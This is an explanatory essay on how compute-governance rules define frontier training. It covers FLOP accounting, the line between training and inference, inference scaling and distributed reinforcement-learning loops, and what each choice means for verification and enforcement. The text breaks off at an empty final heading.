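# Defining frontier training for compute governance: how the definition affects verification and enforcement

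## What a compute rule is and what it needs to define

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power that goes into it. Most compute rules set a threshold, and a company that trains a model with more computation than the threshold takes on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model for dangerous abilities. Some proposed treaties would forbid training above the threshold. The threshold is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order that President Trump later revoked set one at 10²⁶.

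These are totals, whereas chip makers advertise speeds. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations a second performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Reaching the EU's threshold in that week would take about 53,000 such chips running constantly at top speed, which no chip sustains in practice.

Lawmakers want to regulate frontier training, the training of the most capable models, and the compute threshold is a proxy for it. The rule still has to define which computation counts toward the total. This is harder than it looks because of how training works.

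### One training step

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with input text to predict what comes next. The text is split into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in the same way.

Each training step starts with a forward pass. Software runs a batch of text through the model to get a probability for every possible next token, then compares those probabilities with the actual next token. The loss is the size of the error. Each weight is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token.

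In the backward pass, the software works back from the loss through the same arithmetic to find which way and how strongly a small change in each weight would affect the loss. At each layer, it has to calculate the effects of both the weights and the inputs, so this pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, or 4 FLOP per weight per token. The software then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This update takes almost no compute by comparison because it happens once per batch, not once per token. The process then repeats with the next batch.

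Only the update changes the model. A forward pass alone is inference, the computation a chatbot company runs when a customer types a question. Forward passes make up about a third of the arithmetic in training.

Developers train a model in several stages. In pre-training, traditionally the largest stage, the model learns to predict an enormous and varied body of text. Fine-tuning trains the pre-trained model further, usually on a smaller and more selective set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the training software changes the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Once people are using the model, each answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that answering hundreds of millions of users can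 take more computation in total than training did.

### Two ways to count

Adding the two passes together gives 6 FLOP per weight per token, and hence the first of the two standard formulas:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* give the example of a model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion tokens, for which C is about 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹², or 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. D includes repeats, so a model in another of the Commission's examples, which went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, has a D of about 10 trillion.

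For models that use only some of their weights for each token, P should include only those active weights. The formula is an approximation and leaves out some work that grows with the length of the texts, but the omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, compares the short formula's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation.

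The second formula starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed and U the share of that peak they achieved. In language-model training, U is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. One of the Commission's examples is a model with a billion weights whose developer reported 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. That is 1.33 × 10⁹ chip-seconds. At a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP. This model has roughly a quarter as many weights as the first one but used almost nine times the compute, so the number of weights alone is a poor guide to training compute.

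Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. This hardly matters for a model ten times over the threshold, but it does matter for a model close to the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a company that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

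The two methods also require different information. To check 6PD, a regulator must know the model's design and the size of its training data, which companies tend to keep confidential. An outsider can check chips and hours more easily, for instance from a cloud company's records, but those records don't separate training from other work the chips may have done. Neither formula specifies which tokens or hours to count, so that must be decided first.

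### Why regulators use compute, and why they might be wrong to

Compute thresholds are appealing in large part because a developer can estimate training compute as 6PD before renting any chips, whereas testing a model's capabilities requires a trained model. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler make this point in recommending compute as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely.

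The supply of advanced chips is also concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC produces nearly all the advanced processors, and three firms supply the fast memory that goes with them. Most of the finished chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. Training also needs far more chips in one place than use does. According to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can then run it. A government that wants to step in while the operation is still large and easy to see would therefore do so during training.

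A compute rule is useful only if training compute is related to capability, and the relationship is strong at least among frontier models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) analysed the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on a single benchmark. At the frontier, differences in training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance, which makes compute a good way to identify the leading models. The relationship was much less consistent among smaller models, where some developers got the same result with as little as one sixty-first of the compute that others needed, so compute is a rather poor guide to what a mid-sized model can do.

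The main reason for doubt is that the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling as developers find better algorithms and data. The rate is uncertain. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of a factor of ten a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, and warns readers not to rely on the exact number. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a high-end estimate of 60 using subjective weights. At Ho's best guess, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ next year and 10²⁴ the year after.

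*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), however, attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to two innovations that improve efficiency much more in large training runs than in small ones. If that holds generally, a group with few chips cannot simply wait for algorithmic progress to bring a frontier model within its reach, which favours the proxy. But the result extrapolates from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to 10²³ FLOP, so Ho is right to be wary of it.

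How much it matters that training needs less compute over time depends on the threshold's purpose. Erben and colleagues advise regulators to use it to find the ten or twenty most advanced models of the day. Efficiency gains do limited harm to that purpose, since the leading developers benefit from them too and keep using more compute than everyone else. Barnett, also of MIRI, has in mind a ban on training models that could cause a catastrophe, and such a model remains dangerous after others overtake it. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the threshold, until dangerous models could be trained on clusters too small to monitor. Compute therefore seems a good enough proxy for a reporting duty, but it could support a ban only for a limited time. How long is very uncertain, since under Ho's range a hundredfold fall in the compute needed could take anywhere from fourteen months to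 nearly seven years.

A second doubt is that capability depends on more than training compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model. Models can also do better by working longer on each question, which adds nothing to training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that repeated attempts and longer reasoning might let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP reach a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶, though these figures are an illustration, not a measurement. Hooker, whose 2024 critique Ansari takes up, concluded that thresholds are short-sighted. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the function of thresholds, which can be crude because they are a first filter. That seems a fair answer as long as a more precise assessment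 follows.

### Rule, threshold, verification, enforcement

People who call a compute rule "unenforceable" could be referring to its duties, its threshold, its verification or its enforcement. Under the AI Act, the makers of certain general-purpose models have a duty to assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models pose. The threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, determines which makers are presumed to have that duty. Verification means establishing whether a company's figures are true and whether it has left anything out. Enforcement is what the authorities do about a breach. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, have a model recalled from the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

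Verification is the weakest part of the EU's arrangement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that European, American and British arrangements all relied on companies' own figures, and that none had an independent technical means of checking them. The EU's fine of 3% of turnover is large, but it is a serious threat only to companies that expect to be caught.

An actor may hold one of these powers without another. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, treat them as separate jobs for companies that rent out computing power. Such a company could confirm how much compute a customer had used and, as a separate step, cut off a customer who broke the rules. They think it could probably also tell large-scale training from inference, though how well this would work against a customer who tries to deceive it is a separate question.

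Changing the threshold also changes how hard it is to verify compliance. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Each time efficiency gains force regulators to lower the threshold, inspectors have to look for smaller data centres among many more candidates.

Erben and colleagues divide verification into two tasks, which are checking the compute figure for a run that a company has declared and finding runs that nobody declared. An inspector can't begin the first task without knowing what the figure should include, but can get quite far in looking for a secret data centre without knowing this.

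### The four questions

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. A company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, uses 3 × 10²⁴ to have it write practice solutions to mathematics problems, and fine-tunes it on the best of them with another 2 × 10²³. Some weeks later, a second company obtains the weights and trains the model further with 10²⁴ FLOP of its own. Even though every number is known exactly, the drafters of the rule must settle four questions before anyone can tell whether either company has exceeded the threshold.

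1. **Which operations count?** If only the pre-training and fine-tuning steps do, the first company's total is 8.2 × 10²⁴ and it is under the line. If writing the practice solutions counts as well, the total is 1.12 × 10²⁵ and it is over. In 2024 Heim and Koessler could recommend counting pre-training alone, partly because fine-tuning usually came to about 1% of it. A year later Erben and colleagues cited an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek had put about 20% of the compute for its R1 model into the later stages.

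2. **Where does a run begin and end?** The company might have abandoned a first attempt before the one that worked, or might go on updating the model every month after release. Erben and colleagues warn that with continuous training the idea of a separate "training run" becomes blurred, and with it the date on which a company ought to notify anyone.

3. **To which model does the compute belong?** The second company's model contains everything the first company's training put into it. Its total could be 10²⁴ FLOP, or that plus the whole history of the weights, which would put it at 9.2 × 10²⁴ or 1.22 × 10²⁵ depending on the answer to the first question.

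4. **Who is responsible?** Suppose the answer is the larger figure. Both models are then over the line, the first company's at 1.12 × 10²⁵ and the second's at 1.22 × 10²⁵, and the rule has to say who answers for the second one. The company that made it did a small part of the work and may have no record of the rest, while the first company had no hand in the later training. The cloud company that rented out the chips has its billing records and basic technical data on how customers used the hardware, but for anything more detailed, such as which data went into the training, it would need access to the customers' own code and data.

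## The line between training and inference

Whether the first company in that example is over the threshold depends on whether the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP it used to write practice solutions count as training. The chips ran only forward passes, but the company wanted the solutions as training material. Drafters could call this training or inference, depending on whether they define training by what a computation does to the weights, what it later leads to, or why someone ran it.

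### Three criteria

Under an operation criterion, a computation is training if it changes a model's weights. Read literally, this covers only the update at the end of each step, which is a tiny part of the arithmetic. A usable version must also include the forward and backward passes that produce the update, which gives the 6PD formula. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, uses this kind of criterion, defining a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, by the usual method or by another form of search or learning.

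Drafters still have to decide how far back from the weight update to count computation. Erben and colleagues go back one step, counting a computation if it updates the final model's weights directly or creates training inputs that depend on the model's state at that moment. They exclude the computation used to write a textbook with AI, because the textbook could help to train any model. They include the computation used to pick examples that the current model gets wrong, because those examples are useful mainly to that model.

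Under a contribution criterion, a computation is training if some later model would have been less capable without it. The European Commission's general rule is a version of this, under which companies should count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This criterion comes closest to what regulators care about, but it sets no limit on how indirect a contribution can be. A company's engineers may have learnt something from a failed experiment three years ago that improved this year's model. The Commission sets the limit there, excluding compute that helps only through lessons learnt by humans. Some such limit is necessary, but it becomes harder to apply when a program reads the results of an experiment and picks the next training settings.

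Under an intent criterion, a computation is training if someone ran it to make a model more capable. The AI Act's preamble includes similar wording, alongside the Commission's other two ideas. This criterion avoids penalising a company that finds an unexpected use for old data, but it also allows two identical jobs to be classified differently, which gives the company a reason to misreport its intent. The draft treaty addresses the difficulty of proving intent by presuming that unauthorised development over its limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This helps only once an inspector has shown that the limits were exceeded, and the treaty relies on its operation criterion to establish that.

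The criteria also differ in what an inspector would have to know. To apply the operation criterion, an inspector must find out what the chips are doing or compare the weights before and after a job. This evidence is available on site at the time. The contribution criterion requires the inspector to follow a computation's outputs wherever they go, perhaps to another company, for as long as anyone might train on them. A job that counted as inference in March can count as training in June. The intent criterion requires plans, budgets, internal messages and interviews with staff. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues more broadly that looking only for large training runs is relatively unintrusive, because a regulator who goes further must learn what people are using the compute for.

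### Five hard cases

The table applies the criteria, in their plain forms, to five kinds of computation that developers already mix with ordinary training.

| Computation | Operation: does it change weights? | Contribution: does it make a later model more capable? | Intent: did someone run it to enhance capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers whose conversations later become training data | No | Yes, for the conversations used | Usually not, but motives can be mixed |
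| Generating synthetic data | No | Yes, once someone trains on it | Yes |
| Running evaluations | No | Only if the results shape a later model | Depends on the reason for the test |
| Training at the moment of use | Yes | Not if the software restores the old weights | Yes, but perhaps for one answer only |
| Storing notes | No | Not the model, but the system around it | Usually |

Serving a model and training it can be closely linked. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, improves its coding model. The company collects billions of tokens from customers' sessions, turns the customers' reactions into scores, adjusts all the model's weights and tests the result. A cycle takes about five hours, so customers may get a new version several times a day. In a controlled comparison, the model's edits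 survived in customers' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

The sessions contributed to the later model, but Cursor would have had to answer those customers anyway. Cursor wants its data to come from the same version of the model that it is about to update, so the sessions depend on the model's current state. Erben and colleagues' test might therefore count a forward pass that a customer paid for as training, which is an awkward result. Processing a token takes 2 FLOP per weight and training on it takes 6, so if a company trains once on every token it serves, counting the serving as training raises its training compute by a third.

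The gap can be much larger for synthetic data. Suppose a developer generates a hundred solutions and keeps the best ten, using a model the same size as the one it will train. For each token it keeps, it uses 20 FLOP per weight on generation and 6 on training. The operation criterion leaves out the generation, which is more than three-quarters of the total. Erben and colleagues nevertheless recommend excluding reusable synthetic data, partly because the compute behind an example depends on how many others the developer discarded, and partly because a company that makes its data should not get a different total from one that buys the same data. These are good accounting reasons, but a threshold meant to track capability should probably include the generation. Otherwise, a developer could lower its total by moving work from training into data preparation.

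The Commission excludes purely diagnostic evaluations, but some evaluations also help determine which weights a developer uses. At Cursor, test results decide whether new weights go to customers. If a developer trained twenty versions of a model and kept the one with the best scores, the evaluations would be part of a search for better weights, which is close to what the draft treaty means by training. An inspector who looked only at the chips would see forward passes whether the evaluation was diagnostic or part of such a search. Intent doesn't help much in distinguishing the two, since a company can run the same test to find dangers and to track progress. A practical reason to exclude evaluations anyway is that a company near the threshold should not have to worry that more thorough safety testing will push it over.

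### Training at the moment of use

Some systems change a model's weights while answering a query. Researchers call this test-time training, and *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) traces the idea to 2020. *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (2025) describes a simple version. The system checks whether the model is uncertain about a query. If it is, the system generates similar practice examples, fine-tunes the model on them, answers, and restores the original weights before the next query.

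Under the draft treaty's definition, each of those adjustments is a very small training run. Fine-tuning all the weights of a 4-billion-weight model on 10,000 tokens takes 6 × 4 × 10⁹ × 10⁴, or 2.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. About 40 million such runs would total 10²² FLOP, the level at which the treaty's monitoring starts. But adding them up makes little sense when each run starts from the same weights and its changes are discarded afterward.

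Newer designs make it unclear what a weight is. In *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), the software updates part of an existing model as it works through a long text, and this improved a 4-billion-weight model's performance on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) gives the general pattern:

Sₜ = U_θ(Sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the latest token, Sₜ is the model's memory after processing it, and U is the rule that updates the memory. The ordinary weights, θ, stay fixed and determine how U works. Researchers call the changing numbers in S "fast weights". If fast weights count as weights, the model is training whenever it processes a token.

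If a regulator counted every change to fast weights (weights that a model updates as it runs) as training, the rule would cover a lot of ordinary inference. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) groups Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8, open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with models that update fast weights. It does so because both use linear attention, a technique that keeps a running summary of the text in a grid of numbers. Other researchers have shown formally that one kind of test-time training is a form of linear attention. Under such a rule, a Qwen chatbot's normal operation would count as training.

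The obvious fix is to count only changes that outlast the query. This excludes linear attention and systems that restore their weights, but it doesn't settle every case. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes systems that turn their reasoning into lasting add-on memories and others that periodically move recent experience into the long-term weights during a "sleep" phase. A change might last for one answer, one customer's session or the life of the product, so drafters would have to specify how long it must last to count as training.

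### Learning from notes

A system can also learn without changing any weights. A coding assistant, for example, might write down what went wrong after each job and do better on the next one by reading its notes. Ansari cites persistent memory as one reason capability now lies in the software around a model as much as in the model itself. Erben and colleagues leave out techniques that change no weights, and the draft treaty also excludes prompting from the methods it associates with creating frontier models.

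However, developers can later train the content of an assistant's notes into a model's weights. In context distillation, they train a model to answer without a prompt as it previously answered with one. If the prompt contained the assistant's notes, the months of work that produced them start to look like synthetic data generation. Under the contribution criterion, a regulator would then have to count that work retrospectively.

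Of the three criteria, operation still seems the best starting point. An inspector can apply it without knowing a job's history or purpose, and it mostly errs by omitting activities, such as synthetic data generation, that drafters can add by name. The company under inspection holds most of the evidence of contribution or intent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference "may cease to be a reliable governance boundary". That concern is fair for the cases above, but conventional pre-training counts as training under all three criteria, so the uncertainty matters less for a model whose pre-training alone exceeds the threshold.

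### Inference scaling

A model with fixed weights and no notes can still do better by computing for longer before it answers, which is called inference scaling. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes a sequential form, in which the model writes a longer chain of reasoning, from a parallel form, in which it makes many separate attempts and the software picks the best or most common answer. Some systems combine the two. Each tenfold increase in compute tends to raise accuracy by roughly the same amount until progress levels off.

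For a model with 10¹² weights, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. With 10,000 times as much inference, one answer takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is a lot of compute for a chatbot answer but very little compared with a training run, since 500,000 such answers would use 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone who needed only a few very good answers could therefore use vastly more compute on each one.

Extra inference compute helps most on tasks where software can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) report that on a mathematics benchmark, ten times as many attempts helped as much as five times the training compute. On a coding benchmark, a thousandfold increase in inference compute helped more than a hundredfold increase in training compute. They estimate that for most tasks the gains level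 off after inference compute has grown by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which is equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in training compute. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that the gains continue up to a factor of 100,000 to a million, equivalent to 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute.

These estimates rest on a 2023 study and on experiments with models from 2022 to 2024. They may well understate what current models can do, because developers now train models specifically to reason at length. In 2025 Ellis-Mohr and colleagues listed seven large companies with reasoning models, and in September 2026 Ansari said that the cost of inference scaling is sometimes comparable to that of a small training run. However, Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also cite work in which additional inference made answers less accurate.

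### Ord's argument against training thresholds

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues that inference scaling could break the whole approach of regulating by training compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, starts from evidence that ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. As a rule of thumb, then:

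effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of added inference

If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the EU's threshold, is given 10,000 times the usual inference compute (four orders of magnitude), the formula adds 0.7 × 4, or 2.8, to the exponent. The model then performs like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. It would outperform many of the models the threshold is supposed to identify, but its developer would have no obligations under the compute rule.

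Ord argues that such large factors are realistic because o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model, without reaching a plateau. This compares two different models, so it doesn't show how much either one gained from inference alone. Ord also acknowledges that many techniques stop working long before that point, though developers have been raising the limit quickly. The argument is convincing for hard technical problems but weaker for general ability, because inference may not improve every task equally.

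Ord thinks adding inference to the total would not solve the problem. The current rules separate dangerous models from harmless ones, but the amount of inference depends on how each customer uses a model, so the same weights could be under the threshold for one customer and over it for another.

Ord suggests replacing the single threshold with two. One would apply to any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, and a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, would apply to models with post-training that lets them benefit from long inference. The rule would still apply to the model itself, and it would cover some important models. The draft treaty puts DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Both are reasoning models that fall below the EU's threshold.

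Ord concedes that the repair makes the rule more complicated and less clear-cut. It may also be less useful now that leading developers routinely train their models to reason, because the lower threshold would apply to nearly all of them and the higher one would have little effect. It is also unclear what counts as the relevant post-training. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that developers can train a model to reason step by step, but users can also get this behaviour just by asking for it. If a company released a model without such training, somebody else could add it.

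Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting the extra inference compute into training compute and adding it to the total. They estimate that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would normally use around 10¹¹ FLOP per request. If its developer raised that a thousandfold, to 10¹⁴, their exchange rate would put the model's effective training compute at 10²⁶ FLOP. This is more precise than Ord's fix, but the precision is doubtful because the exchange rate varies from task to task. They point out that for mathematics and coding, regulators would have to monitor hundreds of models trained with as little as 10²² or 10²³ FLOP.

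### The reply that deployment is someone else's business

Erben and colleagues give a much simpler answer, which is to count only inference that feeds back into training. They argue that a model's users adopt inference techniques downstream, so the compute those techniques use falls outside a threshold aimed at developers. Treaty proposals have not settled the matter either, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) records disagreement over whether thresholds should include post-training and deployment.

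The reply is right about responsibility when a developer publishes its weights, since the developer can't know how long a stranger will run the model. But many developers also run their models for customers. Ord notes that OpenAI charged ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference. In that case, the developer chose how much inference to sell and presumably knew what the model could do with it. Even a clear division of responsibility doesn't make training compute a better guide to capability.

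A threshold that counts only training compute may be tolerable for a reporting duty, because the ranking of models might not change much if the leading developers all scale up inference as well as training. In that case, regulators could require those developers to test their models with a large inference budget. The EU can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities warrant it, although someone would first have to identify the model.

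A ban has less room for error. The draft treaty's explanatory text acknowledges that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe through inference, governments must control inference as well as training, with more invasive measures. The treaty sets its training limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP to prevent anyone from creating such a model. Ord's formula suggests that this limit leaves a smaller margin than it appears to. To keep a model below the equivalent of 10²⁵ FLOP even after a 10,000-fold increase in inference, the treaty would have to ban training above about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, close to the level where monitoring now begins.

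## Reinforcement-learning loops spread over many machines

Developers also use inference scaling inside training. In a method called expert iteration, they let a model compute for a long time to find better answers than it usually gives, then train it on those answers so that the next version finds them more easily. Most of the computation can be forward passes, and the machines that run them can be in a different country from the machines that update the weights.

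### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed the method for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. Their program had a fast part and a slow part. The fast part, the apprentice, was a neural network that looked at a position and immediately proposed a move. The slow part, the expert, was a tree search, which normally ran 10,000 simulations from a position before choosing a move. Each round of training had four steps:

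1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records which moves it prefers.
3. The software trains a new apprentice to predict the expert's preferences.
4. The new apprentice steers the search towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger for the next round.

The last step makes a large difference. In one test, a search guided by a trained apprentice won 97% of its games against the same search without one. A search given twice as many simulations instead of an apprentice won only 56%.

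The search was orders of magnitude slower than the calculations that trained the network, so the program spent most of its running time producing training examples. The result of each search fits in less than a kilobyte. As Anthony and colleagues pointed out, this makes it easy to divide the searches among many machines, even if the connections between them are very slow.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in much the same way. Erben and colleagues estimate that its search used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move and the training on that move used 10¹¹, a ratio of 540 to 1. A regulator who counted only the training would record less than 0.2% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would also count the search, because the positions it produced depended on the network's state at the time.

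### The loop for language models

With language models, developers usually replace the tree search with repeated attempts at the same problem. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the newest of three main types of post-training. It suits tasks whose answers software can check. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, divide each turn of the loop into four phases:

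1. The model makes several attempts at each problem in a batch. Researchers call an attempt a rollout.
2. A program or another model scores the attempts, for instance by comparing the final answer with the correct one or by running tests on the code.
3. The training software works out which attempts did better than the others and updates the weights accordingly.
4. The software sends the new weights to the machines that generate attempts, and the loop starts again.

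A common way to compare attempts in the third phase is to give each one an "advantage":

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and four are right. With a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the model learns from both. But if all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, even though the developer used compute to generate them.

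Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) describe a real run in unusual detail in *INTELLECT-3*. Their company, Prime Intellect, trained a model with 106 billion weights, of which 12 billion are active for each token. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, for a total of 4,096 attempts of up to 65,536 tokens each. Each step took about 25 minutes.

### Which machines do what

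Prime Intellect used 60 machines with eight Nvidia H200 chips each. Sixteen updated the weights and 44 generated attempts. A small program on an ordinary processor passed attempts from the generators to the trainers and sent new weights back. Scoring the attempts needed few AI chips. To check answers to programming problems, the company ran the model's code in more than 4,000 sandboxes (isolated environments for untrusted software) at a time.

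Other developers divide the work similarly. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller run with 8 chips for updates and 16 for generation. In *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the generating group is also larger than the training group, and scoring runs on a separate cluster. The training group can be small even for a large model. *MOLT* (2026) reports 28 updates to a 753-billion-weight model with 256 chips in the training group.

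Generating outputs and updating the model also suit different hardware. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) presents a system that runs the loop on a mix of chip types, so a regulator who watched only the most powerful chips could miss part of the loop.

The share of the work that is generation depends on whether one measures time or arithmetic. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier studies in which generation took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of each step's time. They measured 49% themselves, and 58% with longer answers. In *Selective Rollout* (2026), which trained a model to carry out tasks over many turns, the figure was about 95%.

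These shares of time probably overstate the share of FLOP. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time fetching weights from memory, so they achieve a smaller fraction of their top speed than in training. A regulator who estimated FLOP from the whole loop's chip-hours, assuming a utilisation typical of training, would therefore get too high a total.

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) report in *INTELLECT-2* that generation took about 4.5 times as many FLOP as training in an earlier Prime Intellect run, on a model with 32 billion weights. They expect the ratio to rise, because most attempts at harder problems fail and only a few contain much for the model to learn from.

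*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) breaks the total into three parts:

F(total) = F(generation) + F(update) + F(scoring)

If a program does the scoring, the last term is close to zero. With the usual 2 FLOP per weight for each token generated and 6 for each token trained on, and with k as the fraction of generated tokens that the developer uses,

generation / updates = 2 / 6k = 1 / 3k

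A developer that trains on every token therefore uses a third as much compute for generation as for updates. The two are equal when it trains on one token in three. The ratio of 4.5 that Jaghouar and colleagues measured corresponds to training on about one in fourteen, although a real system does some work that this formula leaves out.

### Delay and distance

In the simplest version of the loop, the trainers wait until every attempt in the batch is finished, and the generators then wait for the new weights. A few very long attempts can leave most of the chips idle. Asynchronous systems avoid this by letting the generators keep using slightly old weights while the trainers work on the next version.

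Senghaas and colleagues went further and replaced the weights while the model was still generating an answer. The generators paused, loaded the new version and continued from where they had stopped, so several versions of the model could contribute to a single attempt. The software discarded any attempt that involved more than eight versions. Without these mid-answer updates, each step took more than twice as long.

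A model might learn less well from attempts made by its older versions. Jaghouar and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights and found that delays of up to four steps made no noticeable difference to its scores. This tolerance for delay allows the generators to be far from the trainers.

They then ran the loop for the 32-billion-weight model over the internet, with volunteers around the world generating the attempts. A central cluster updated the weights and sent them out through relay servers. Each new version was 62 gigabytes and took an average of 14 minutes to reach everyone. The volunteers uploaded their attempts to a remote folder, other machines checked them, and the trainers read the files that passed. The generators used weights that were about two steps behind, and the trainers hardly had to wait because a training step took about 22 minutes.

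This would be much harder with ordinary training, in which the chips have to combine their results at every step. Generators don't need to communicate with each other, and they send back little data. Even if all 4,096 attempts in a step of the *INTELLECT-3* run reached their maximum length, they would contain about 268 million tokens, or roughly one gigabyte at four bytes per token.

The weights are the larger load, but developers can compress them. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of the weights used by the generators don't change after each step. This is because the trainers keep a precise copy of every weight, while the generators use a rounded one. A weight of 0.01 has to change by about 0.00004 before its rounded value changes, and a typical reinforcement-learning step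 moves it by only about 0.000003. The trainers can therefore send only the 1% of rounded values that changed. For a model with 7 billion weights, this cut each transfer from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes, and the generators ended up with exactly the same weights as they would have after a full transfer. Miahi and Belilovsky measured the effect on models of up to 7 billion weights and tried the method over the public internet.

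Cursor, the code-editor company, has used a similar technique on a much larger model. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), its training job used AI chips in three regions. Another company, Fireworks AI, ran the generation on clusters in the United States and Europe. The model has about a trillion weights, but the changes at each step compressed to a few gigabytes. Cursor uploaded these changes to cloud storage, and each generating cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the new version of the model. None of those clusters needed a direct connection to the training cluster.

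Sending the full weights is still practical within a fast network. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) cites a system that updates all the weights of Kimi K2, another trillion-weight model, across thousands of chips in about 20 seconds. Developers who place their machines far apart therefore do so by choice, for cost or convenience, and a developer could also do so to avoid attention.

### Counting the loop

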